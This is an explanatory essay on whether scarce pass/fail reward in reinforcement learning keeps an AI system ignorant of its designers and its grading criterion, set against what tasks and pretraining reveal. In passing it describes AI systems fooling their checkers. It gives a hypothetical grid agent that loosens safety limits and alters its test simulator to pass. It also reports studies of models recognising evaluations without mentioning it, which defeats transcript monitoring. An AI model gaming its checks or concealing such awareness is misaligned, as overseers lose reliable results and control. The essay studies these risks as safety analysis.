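# Whether Scarce Reward Information Protects Anything When Tasks and Pretraining Reveal the Designer

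## What reward bandwidth is and what it might hide

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score can carry very little information. For example, a language model that writes a program may be told only whether it passed or failed. Reward bandwidth is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that such scores can carry, either for one attempt or over a whole training run. Some hope that a low reward bandwidth could keep a system from learning much about the people who built it. Others reply that the tasks, and the text from which the system first learned language, had already revealed those people to it before the first score.

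*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the coding case, using short Python exercises from a public collection. Each prompt asks for only a function, with no explanation, and shows the first test the function should pass. A checker runs the code against all the tests, with a ten-second limit, and counts the exercise as solved only if every test passes.

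Suppose an exercise of this kind asks for the largest number in a list, and the visible test uses a list of three numbers. One hidden test uses an empty list, and the prompt leaves unclear whether the function should then return nothing or raise an error. The prompt suggests that the people who set the exercise write English and use Python, and its request for bare code suggests that a machine does the marking. The model may have learned much more from earlier training text, such as which companies train coding models and what sort of tests they run. If the rest of the program was right, the verdict adds only whether the model's guess about the empty list matched the hidden test.

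### How the training works

A language model is first pretrained to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, and every token supplies a correction. The expectations about the world that it has after pretraining, including those about AI developers and how they grade, are its pretrained prior.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. The reward is the system's score for that episode, usually one number at the end, and the grader is whatever produces that number. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) lists the options for grading a coding agent: a count of the unit tests it passes, a model that imitates human ratings, a score derived from a written constitution, or some mixture of these. Task content is everything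 else the system sees during a task: the prompt, files, tools, environment, and the order in which the tasks come.

In the usual set-up, the training algorithm uses the reward to change the numbers inside the network, and the model never reads the reward itself. Mao and colleagues work with a common method, group relative policy optimisation, which samples several attempts at the same problem and compares them. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 1 and 0, the algorithm gives them weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1. It then makes every token of the first and third attempts more likely and every token of the other two less likely, regardless of which line of the program was good. If all four pass, or all four fail, every weight is zero and these rewards do not change the model. So "learning from reward" means only that training changes the system's behaviour in a way that depends on the rewards. The system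 need not think explicitly about them.

### Why anyone would want a system ignorant of its designers

"The designer" here means the people or organisation that builds, trains and tests a system. A "restricted system" is an AI that the designer deliberately keeps from learning about people or about itself.

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave several reasons for caution about advanced systems that contain "human models", meaning models of what people approve of or, more broadly, of how people think. They discuss humans in general, but designers are an important special case because they check the work.

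Their main reason concerns that checking. They imagine a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its builders test it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with good arguments. How much this should reassure the builders depends on what the system knows about people. If it knows a great deal about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it also has an accurate model of human approval, its search may settle on a design that only looks good, and such designs may well be easier to find. The builders' check is then no longer independent of the system they are checking. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past papers instead of the subject, so that higher marks become a worse measure of what the student knows.

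The same knowledge would help a system do things that nobody planned to audit. A system that can predict which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook can more easily break into a secured computer, hide its activity or manipulate an overseer.

The first advanced systems may well contain bugs, and Kumar and Garrabrant argue that buggy behaviour is more dangerous when it depends on human preferences. In their toy example, a bug flips the sign of a system's objective. A system that mistakenly minimises success at abstract puzzles does little harm, while one that minimises an accurate measure of what people want will seek out what people most dislike. In 2019, OpenAI reported a small real case in which a code change flipped the sign of a language model's reward, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that human raters had been told to score lowest.

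Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system with no model of people is hard to use, because someone must first turn a useful aim into a specification that does not depend on human wants. They also concede that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever set them. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a safe objective for a very capable agent that pursues outcomes would require the designer to convey an impractically large number of bits about the designer's own preferences. On their account, a designer who conveys little has to limit what the system can do. This confines the case for ignorance to systems with narrow jobs or modest powers.

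### Counting the bits in a reward

The word "bandwidth" comes from communication engineering, where engineers measure a channel's throughput in bits per second. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) compares a learning agent to such a channel. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. More generally, learning that an event of probability *p* has happened gives log₂(1/*p*) bits (Scarlett, *Information Theory*, 2025), so a fair coin landing heads gives one bit and a certain event gives none. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all possible outcomes, so it measures how uncertain someone is before learning the outcome.

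For a reward that is either pass or fail, with probability *p* of a pass, the entropy is

H₂(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

This can never exceed one bit, and it reaches one bit only when passing is exactly as likely as failing.

| Chance of a pass | Bits if it passes | Bits if it fails | Average bits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
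| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

At a 1% pass rate, a pass carries more than six bits of information, but it comes only once in a hundred attempts. The other ninety-nine verdicts carry almost none, because everyone expected them. The table is symmetrical, so a system that passes 99% of the time also gets an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. Rare passes also limit what the model can learn from comparing attempts within a group. With groups of eight attempts and a 1% pass rate, about 92% of the groups contain only failures, and the rewards from those groups don't change the model.

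A signal with *k* possible values has at most log₂ *k* bits of entropy, so a whole-number mark from 0 to 10 could carry about 3.5 bits. Grader errors reduce the information. If a flaky test suite reverses one verdict in ten at random, a fifty-fifty signal keeps only 0.53 bits about whether the program was right. The joint entropy of many rewards cannot exceed the sum of their separate entropies, so *n* pass/fail episodes carry at most *n* bits. For the two training runs counted in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, that limit is about 320,000 and 5.3 million bits.

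These are all upper bounds on how much information the best possible learner could extract from the rewards. A real training algorithm may extract much less.

### The designer and the criterion

A system could learn who its designers are and what they want it for, including the company, the product and the intended customers. It could also learn the criterion, which is the rule the grader actually uses to score attempts. It can learn either without the other. A model may learn that a particular company is training it to write software for paying customers without learning that the checker tests its code on an empty list. A system trained only on abstract grid puzzles may learn to very reliably produce whatever its checker accepts without learning that companies exist.

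The criterion is also distinct from the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues use one function for the designer's true preferences over outcomes and another for the proxy that the agent optimises, because they consider the true preferences too complex to write down. Knowledge of the criterion can be harmful because of this gap. A reward-seeking system, which lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, could use a fact about the hidden tests even where the designer would be dismayed to see it used.

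Once the task and the attempt are fixed, the verdict depends only on the criterion and perhaps some random error in marking, so the designer's identity can affect it only through the criterion. By the data processing inequality, which Tulsiani (2025) proves in *Information and Coding Theory*, rewards therefore can never carry more information about the designer than about the criterion. Task content is not limited in this way, because the designer writes or chooses it and it can carry traces unrelated to marking, such as a company's name at the top of a source file.

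A pass/fail reward is a poor way to find out who is doing the training, and a restricted system that did find out would most likely have learned it another way. The dispute over the criterion is harder to resolve.

### What the reward adds to everything else

Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the average reduction for someone who already knows Z. By the chain rule, the information that several sources jointly provide about Y is the sum of what each source adds for someone who already has the earlier ones.

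Write C for the criterion, P for pretraining, T for task content, A for the system's own attempts and R for the rewards. Then

I(C; P, T, A, R) = I(C; P) + I(C; T | P) + I(C; R | P, T, A).

The amount a system could learn about the criterion is the sum of what pretraining provides, what the tasks add to that, and what the rewards add once the system already has the pretraining, the tasks and a record of its own attempts.

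The rule also includes a term for the information that the attempts themselves add, I(C; A | P, T). In the coding case this term is zero, because the model writes its program in one go, using only what it already has and some randomness. Over many episodes, the attempts depend on earlier rewards, so we apply the rule to each episode in turn, conditioning on everything that has happened so far, and sum the reward terms.

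The A on the right matters because a verdict can carry more information when the attempt is known. Suppose the two treatments of the empty list are equally likely to be right, and the model picks between them by tossing a fair coin. The verdict alone then carries zero bits about the rule, because a pass is equally likely whichever treatment is right. Given the attempt, the same verdict settles the rule and so carries one bit. Tulsiani uses three binary variables with this structure to show that extra knowledge can raise the information in a signal.

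More often, extra knowledge reduces the information the reward gives about the criterion. If the prompt had stated the rule for empty lists, the verdict would have added nothing about the criterion, though it might still have been hard to predict. A model that knows exactly how a grader marks arithmetic, and gets half its sums right, receives up to one bit per episode about its own arithmetic and none about the grader's rule. The one-bit cap on the reward is therefore a loose upper bound on the last term of the equation, which can stay at zero through a long run of passes and failures that look informative.

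One limit of the measure is that it counts information as available whether or not a given system can extract it. Mao and colleagues point out that a mathematical question already determines its answer, so in this sense the answer gives no further information to anyone who has the question, even though a model may be unable to work it out. The same is true of a criterion described on some obscure page of the pretraining text. A reward could therefore add no information in the formal sense and still lead a system to act on information that was already in its tasks or pretraining text.

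The measure also deliberately ignores how important the information is, which Scarlett's notes set aside at the start as too subjective to quantify. Mao and colleagues point out that someone who uses correct answers to pick one of eight trained models passes on at most three bits about those answers, yet "one bit can choose between a perfect and a poor candidate". The same puzzle arises on a larger scale when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the observation that this training works even though the model receives only a single number, often binary, at the end of an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

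The debate is therefore about how large the last term, I(C; R | P, T, A), is and how much it matters. One position holds that scarcity protects, because a system that gets a bit or less per attempt, and little else, cannot learn much about its designer or the criterion. Another holds that scarcity does not matter, because the tasks and the pretraining text have already revealed both. The third accepts that the reward carries little information but holds that a system can learn only from the reward which of the many goals visible in its tasks and text the grader favours.

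## The case that scarce reward information protects

It is not clear that anyone has defended scarce reward as a safeguard in its own right, so a reader has to assemble the case from work on other questions. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, a company that trains AI models, counted the bits of information in reinforcement learning to explain why a small add-on to a network can absorb everything the rewards teach. The philosopher Toby Ord compared reward with pretraining to judge how far reinforcement learning would scale. Marklund and colleagues asked when a fixed objective becomes dangerous. Kumar and Garrabrant come closest in *Thoughts on Human Models*, since they want systems that know little about people, but they do not propose scarce reward as the way to get them.

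In this argument, a designer keeps a restricted system's pretraining and tasks almost free of information about people, so that the reward is the only regular message from the designer to the system. Training can extract at most one bit about the criterion from each pass/fail reward, and what the designer wants is far too complex to describe in a few million bits. The system therefore becomes good at its tasks but remains a poor judge of the people who check its work.

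Kumar and Garrabrant make one argument that depends on scarcity. They admit that a system with no model of people can still end up fooling its builders, because the builders repeatedly test it, reject versions with visible flaws and debug it, which favours versions whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside training, partly because training applies it more often. A team that approves or rejects twenty versions passes at most twenty bits about its judgement into the final design, while a training run that scores five million attempts by the same judgement could pass up to five million.

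### A ceiling on what training can extract

A single verdict carries little information, even though the update that follows it can change every weight in a network with billions of them. Suppose we fix the starting weights, the tasks and the random numbers the model uses to write its attempts. Two training runs can then differ only if some verdict differs. After one pass/fail episode there are at most two possible models, after three there are at most eight, and after *n* there are at most 2ⁿ. Someone who inspected every weight at the end could work out at most which of those runs had taken place.

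In the notation of the previous section, with S for the random numbers and W for the final weights,

I(C; W | P, T, S) ≤ H(R₁, …, Rₙ) ≤ *n*.

This again follows from the data processing inequality, because the criterion can affect the weights only through the rewards. The result holds for any training algorithm.

In real training runs, *n* is fairly small. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That gives at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, which is less than most phone photographs. Even the smallest adapter that Thinking Machines used, an add-on of about three million numbers,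 had more than enough capacity for the MATH run.

These counts overstate the information in the reward, because they treat every verdict as a new bit. The 32 attempts at a MATH problem share one correct answer. If they end in four different answers and the checker accepts only one answer, there are only five possible sets of verdicts, since either one of the four is right or none is. The 32 verdicts together then give someone who can see the attempts at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. If every problem were like this, the whole run would convey at most about 23,000 bits about the answers, and only a small part of that could concern anything more general, such as whether the checker accepts 0.5 in place of ½.

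How much a ceiling like this protects depends on the size of the secret. If a designer's hidden test suite takes up ten million bits after compression, a run as long as DeepSeek's could not reveal all of it, whatever the algorithm. A single loophole takes far fewer bits. If a system considers a thousand shortcuts equally plausible, ten bits are enough to identify the one that works. The ceiling alone would protect that secret only if the designer stopped training after a handful of episodes.

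A second, weaker obstacle is that a verdict gives information only about what the system tried, so a shortcut it never attempts stays hidden however long training lasts. A system that stumbles on the shortcut once in 100,000 attempts would find it about three times in the MATH run. This makes discovery slow, but the delay depends on how the system explores, and a system that already suspects the shortcut will try it sooner.

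### Reward against pretraining

These totals are small beside the information in text, as Ord shows in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, so a token carries about 16 bits if all tokens are equally likely. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. A model well into pretraining can predict most of the next token from the preceding text, and Ord puts the remaining information at about 3 bits. As a check, he takes GPT-4 to have about 10¹² parameters, enough to store some 3 × 10¹³ bits, and to have trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. The close match surprised him, and he suspects that waste in learning and waste in storage happen to cancel out.

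For reinforcement learning, Ord starts from episode length. DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. A single pass/fail verdict at the end therefore supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, Ord guesses a million output tokens per attempt, which brings the figure below a millionth of a bit. He puts the loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 per hour of training. Thinking Machines estimated a factor of about 1,000 for episodes of a few thousand tokens.

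The gap is even wider for whole runs. Ord's figures for GPT-4 imply about 3 × 10¹³ bits from pretraining, nearly six million times the ceiling on reward information for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though these are different models and only the order of magnitude means much. At 3 bits per token, all the rewards in the MATH run match about 107,000 tokens of ordinary text, roughly the length of a novel. If a system knows a great deal about the company that built it, the rewards are very unlikely to be the source. This is encouraging for defenders of scarcity, because a designer who could clean up the pretraining text would remove nearly all the information about the company.

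But protection depends on the number of reward bits per run, so the ratio per token is a poor guide to secrecy. Ord divides by tokens because he cares about how much computing is used. Making each episode ten times longer cuts the bits per token by a factor of ten without changing the bits per episode. Longer episodes also usually let the system read more files, use more tools and see more of the environment before each verdict. The reward looks so small in Ord's comparison partly because the system has so much else to look at.

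Ord also cautions that a designer could award partial credit. A 32-bit score would in theory raise the limit to 32 bits per episode, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Developers have good reason to use richer reward signals because they make training cheaper, so a designer who relied on scarcity for safety would have to resist that incentive.

Ord's last caution most weakens the protective case. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of very little use to a learner. He therefore allows that the argument from bits may "carry a lot less weight" than it seems to. Reward gives the system information about how a grader reacted to its own behaviour, and very few of the 3 × 10¹³ bits of pretraining concern that.

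Ord guesses that reinforcement learning works despite its inefficiency because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made them worse at learning another. If Ord is right, reward training should leave a coding system ignorant of many things about its designer that have nothing to do with code. But it should teach the system a lot about how its code is marked, because that is part of the narrow skill being trained.

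Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the same arithmetic. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports their view that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviours the pretrained model already had. If so, a system with no notion of a grader could never acquire one from rewards. This cannot be true of reinforcement learning in general, since DeepMind's Atari systems began with random weights and learned to play from the screen and the score. It may be closer to the truth for a short run on pass/fail rewards, which is the case a defender of scarcity has in mind.

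### Preferences that are too complex for the channel

The argument so far has been about the criterion. A second argument is that the designer's wishes may be too complicated for a narrow channel to convey.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the point about human behaviour. Someone who eats cake every day may value cake above their health, or may value their health but have little willpower. The behaviour is the same either way, so a full account of a person's preferences and biases contains more information than a full record of what they do. An observer needs extra assumptions to choose between the explanations. A reward reveals much less than a full record of behaviour, so it ought to reveal even less about the preferences and biases behind it.

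Marklund and colleagues formalize the complexity of preferences in a theorem. In their model, an outcome is a complete history of what happens, and the designer's true preferences, *r\**, give every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message of *k* bits about these preferences. The agent uses the message to build a proxy, *r̂*, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. To represent a very capable agent, they assume it knows exactly how its environment works. Everything the proxy reflects about the preferences came through the message, so *k* must be at least I(*r\**; *r̂*), the mutual information between the preferences and the proxy.

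They then define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot with a random, untrained network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless and harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises some random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably be terrible for people. The designer picks a safety threshold, *v*, somewhere between these two levels of performance, and anything below it counts as a catastrophe. Let *u* stand for the average score from pursuing an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that score. Let *p* be the highest probability, across all outcomes, that a capable agent which aims at a given outcome can actually bring it about. Theorem 1 says that an agent whose expected score is at least *v* must have a proxy with

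I(*r\**; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))].

The part in square brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer, because pointing to one of them takes more bits. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer writes the message without knowing which outcomes are attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer must list about a million good ones to expect that the agent can reach one.

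The minimum depends heavily on *p*. With invented values of *v* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.001, the brackets come to about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer must convey at least 4 million bits, slightly less than the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If *p* is one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion bits, about 750 times that ceiling. Marklund and colleagues think the real minimum is far higher. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, an outcome includes every future prompt, log and test result, so describing one could take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

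The theorem makes strong assumptions. It treats the scores of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns people hate one blackout learns nothing about a blackout on the next street. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limit and prove a second version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and not at all between groups. They argue that the bound can be just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They also assume that preferences carry no information about what is attainable, and that the designer fixes the objective in advance. A designer who can watch the agent and answer its questions may need to convey less at the outset.

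Even if we grant all of this, the result supports the protective case less than it first appears to, because the *k* bits cover everything the proxy reflects about human preferences, whatever the source, and a language model may have learned much of that from text. A narrow reward limits what an AI learns about preferences only if the reward is its only source of information about them. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that if an AI already understands human concepts, a short instruction to treat a body of psychology research as roughly true might supply all the assumptions it lacks. The complexity of preferences would then be a poor guide to how many bits the designer has to send.

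The theorem also concerns only the designer's wishes, and the criterion can be far simpler. Preferences over every possible future may well be too complex to write down, but the criterion for a coding task is already written in a file. The theorem sets no minimum on the number of bits a system needs to learn the file's contents.

### Too ignorant to be useful

Marklund and colleagues wrote their theorem as a warning, and it makes scarce reward information look dangerous for a capable system, because an agent that optimises hard for an objective built from few bits falls below the safety threshold. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a reward that depends on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits,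 then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Better knowledge of what the designer cared about might have prevented this.

The general form of the objection is a counting argument. Picking one goal out of *N* equally plausible goals takes log₂ *N* bits, and *N* is enormous if a system is to do what people want across a wide range of situations. The bits might come from a detailed specification, from rewards or from pretraining, but in each case the system ends up with information about what people want. A designer therefore cannot have a broadly useful system that is also ignorant of human wishes. Kumar and Garrabrant raise the similar concern that some of the human abilities we would like to automate may carry a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

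The natural reply is that a narrow system needs far fewer bits. A program that checks mathematical proofs is short, and it accepts or rejects a proof without referring to what people want. A system trained against such a checker can become very good at finding proofs while learning almost nothing about human wishes from its rewards. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggest that some safety methods that now depend on human feedback might still work with a purely algorithmic judge.

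When a system's task is narrow, people must supply the missing information by deciding which theorems are worth proving and what to do with the proofs. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how even a complete solution to theorem proving, or to manufacturing with atomic precision, would lead to a better future, and they do not find the answer obvious. Their transit example is harder still, because a transit network exists for people to use, and any adequate description of the task will include some information about what passengers need.

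Marklund and colleagues also prove a result that favours the narrow or weak system. In their Theorem 3, the agent receives a penalty for straying from an even mixture of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. For any limit on the number of bits, however low, some proxy within that limit and some setting of the penalty let the agent do better on average than those uninformed policies. The theorem requires only that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. So a system with very little information about people's wishes can be safe and somewhat useful if it does not optimise too hard.

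The theorem shows that such a setting exists, but it gives no method for finding it, and the gain could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues compare the penalty to two common practices, stopping training early and keeping a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning. The second practice differs from the theorem because the theorem starts from a policy with no information about the designer, whereas a pretrained language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about the people who build and test such models.

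## The case that tasks and pretraining already reveal the designer

A designer who wants to keep a system ignorant has to account for everything it could learn from, and the reward carries by far the least information. As Kumar and Garrabrant concede in *Thoughts on Human Models*, even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever set it, and more if that person designed it to represent a problem people care about. Suppose a delivery company wants better routes and presents the problem as counters moving around a grid. If the counters move more slowly through the central squares twice a day, the grid looks very like a city with a rush hour.

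According to this argument, a designer who limits the reward to one bit but leaves the tasks and pretraining text unrestricted has limited only the smallest source of information about themselves. The argument's strength depends on how much a system can infer from its tasks and pretraining text, and researchers have measured a fair amount of this.

### What an arranged environment gives away

Kumar and Garrabrant point to work that deliberately uses the leak to infer preferences. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a household robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest route. Alice forgot to mention it, so the reward covers only reaching the door, and a robot that pursued this reward alone would smash the vase. But the vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the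 room for some time, and she would probably have broken it by now if she did not care about it.

Their algorithm makes this precise. Let θ stand for a guess about what Alice cares about, s₀ for the room as the robot finds it, and T for the number of steps Alice took before that. The probability of finding the room in this state is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T, a₋T, …, s₋₁, a₋₁, s₀ | θ),

where the sum runs over every sequence of earlier states *s* and actions *a* that could have led to s₀. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when little hangs on the choice. The algorithm then searches for the θ that makes the observed room most probable.

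This evidence can be strong. Suppose that someone who doesn't care about the vase has a one-in-ten chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room. The vase then survives fifty crossings with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A careful person leaves it whole nearly every time, so a single look at the intact vase favours a careful Alice over a careless one by nearly 200 to one.

Shah and colleagues tried the algorithm in several small grid worlds. In the one most relevant to scarce reward, they specified a reward of zero everywhere, so it gave the robot no information about what to do. The robot found two apples in a basket that had started out empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples in baskets, and harvested more.

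The researchers had given the robot an exact model of its world, though, and had chosen by hand which features it should consider, such as the number of apples in baskets. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reduced this help by having the system learn the features from data and simulate backwards from what it observed. Given one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method inferred how the cheetah could have got there and reproduced the balance. It still needed a simulator of the cheetah's world.

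*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts rewards and arranged environments into one framework by treating each as a choice a person makes from a set of options. Someone who rewards or punishes a robot picks one of two options. Someone who leaves a room in a certain state has in effect picked that state from all the possible ones. A room with twenty objects, each either in place or out of place, has about a million possible states, so its state can carry up to 20 bits of information, while the reward carries at most one.

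A folder of program files is also an arranged environment. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) uses the example of a house of cards, which we know not to knock over because someone clearly took trouble to build it. A leap-year test in a billing program is similar evidence of what its programmer wanted. But the programmer may not be the designer. If an AI company collects its tasks from public software projects, the files mostly reveal what those projects' programmers wanted. Evidence about the company itself comes from its choice of projects and from what it added, such as the instructions around the task.

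### What models infer about an author

Pretraining gives a model the background it needs to interpret such traces. Developers publish much about their methods, as Thinking Machines and Mao et al. did, so a model trained on such papers may have a fair idea of how a grader will mark its code before its first attempt. A designer could filter this text out of the pretraining data, but would have to find all of it.

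Models can use what they learned in pretraining to identify who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without web access, tools, a list of candidates or writing samples. One set of texts contained 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine learning conference in 2020. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Since the models could not have memorised the answers, they must have matched each review to what they knew about the reviewer from elsewhere.

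That knowledge is very uneven. Fable 5.2 identified none of the conference reviewers whose names it had rated as unfamiliar, but correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by those it had rated most familiar. On Reddit, it identified who wrote 2% of comments by people with no other recent activity in the same forum, and 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts there in a year. It also did better on longer texts, correctly attributing 43% of stories longer than 4,000 words but only 4 of 29 stories shorter than 500. A designer whose staff publish little and write short prompts therefore gets some protection, at least for the staff's names.

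Disguising an author's style gives only partial protection. When Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite texts to hide the style, Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying the author fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and only from 35% to 31% on research papers. Part of the reason is that the subject matter is also a clue. For 34 recent papers, they gave Opus 5.5 just the title and abstract and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named an author of the paper 53% of the time. This fell to 12% when it saw only five keywords and rose to 76% when it saw the full text. A specialist task may therefore point to a small group of people even after someone has rewritten it to disguise its style.

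Models can also recognise text that other models wrote. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 20% of the rest. If a designer has a language model write the training tasks, the tasks may therefore reveal which company made that model. That company need not be the designer, because anyone can buy access to such models.

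The evidence for program code is older and comes from an easier test. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews experiments in which language models judged whether two pieces of code had the same author. The models scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With one sample of code from each of several hundred programmers, they matched new code to the right programmer about two-thirds of the time. A restricted system would lack those samples unless its pretraining text contained the programmers' public work.

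*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes inferring personal attributes from text as well established, but reports that six frontier models misjudged writers' ages, with badly calibrated confidence, in a test built from cases that go against stereotype. The models seem to have relied partly on how a typical writer of a given age sounds. A model that guesses at its designer from a prompt may likewise infer a typical AI company.

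In all these experiments, researchers asked the model directly who wrote the text. A model that can answer correctly won't necessarily work out who the author is, or use that information, while trying to fix a program.

### Recognising tests and makers

A model can also tell from a task that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this knowledge inside six open-weight models. They used sixteen pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then checked whether this direction also separated ordinary user conversations from the questions in an honesty test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation,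 all six models scored above 0.7 at their best layer.

Heidari and colleagues also examined the Olmo family of models at successive stages of training. The separation was already present in models that had only been pretrained, and it became clearer after the developers trained them on example conversations. So the models did not need reinforcement learning to develop the separation. The evidence has weaknesses. User conversations and honesty questions differ in subject and style as well as purpose, the result comes from the best of many layers, and several Olmo layers did worse than chance. A random direction separated the prompts less well, which is some evidence that the result is not just noise.

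A model's answers are a poor guide to what it recognises. Heidari and colleagues had another model check the six models' answers to the honesty questions for signs of awareness, and it found none in at least 94% of each model's answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports UK AI Security Institute figures for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%. A designer who checks transcripts for signs that a model has worked out the secret could therefore easily miss that it has.

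Some models can also identify what a test is for. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 read transcripts of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and often worked out their precise purpose. A test's purpose reveals more about the criterion than a company's name does, because it strongly suggests which behaviour will count as good.

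Models are less consistent about who made them. The most favourable result comes from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), in which four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the correct model family in 314 of 320 trials. Older models without a reasoning step were much less sure. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to confuse models about their identity and found that most of the false claims named organisations like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even models that can identify their own family can fail to recognise their own work. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), only four or five of ten models ever named themselves as the author of a text.

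The wrong answers fit the idea that a model guesses the companies it has read most about, although some of these models may have trained on text written by better-known companies' models. Either way, a restricted system could be confident and wrong about who made it. This may matter little for the criterion, because if most companies mark code in similar ways, a model that believes OpenAI made it could still predict quite well how a different company will mark its work.

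### One coding task and its verdict

A realistic training task might be about 300 words long and include a complaint that some invoices come out one cent too high, a description of the program, and instructions for submitting a fix. A careful reader could infer a good deal from it.

| Detail in the prompt | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|
| Totals in euros with 21% sales tax | The program serves businesses in a country with that rate, such as Spain or the Netherlands |
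| A ticket number and a curt note from a maintainer | The task probably comes from a real software project |
| "Return only a patch" | A program, not a person, will probably handle the answer first |
| "Do not edit the tests folder" | Tests decide the result, and someone expects attempts to tamper with them |
| A time limit and a note that the internet is off | The designer runs many attempts and wants no outside help |
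| "Round to the nearest cent", with no rule for exact half-cents | Part of the criterion remains open |

Suppose that half of all attempts pass, so that the verdict gives one full bit of information. If the fix passes, it passed every hidden test, and if one of those tests includes an exact half-cent, the system also got the rounding rule right. If the fix fails, the rounding may be wrong, or the program may have crashed, run too slowly or broken some other feature, and the system can't tell which from the verdict. Either way, the system learns nothing from the verdict about Spain, the maintainer or the company that runs the training.

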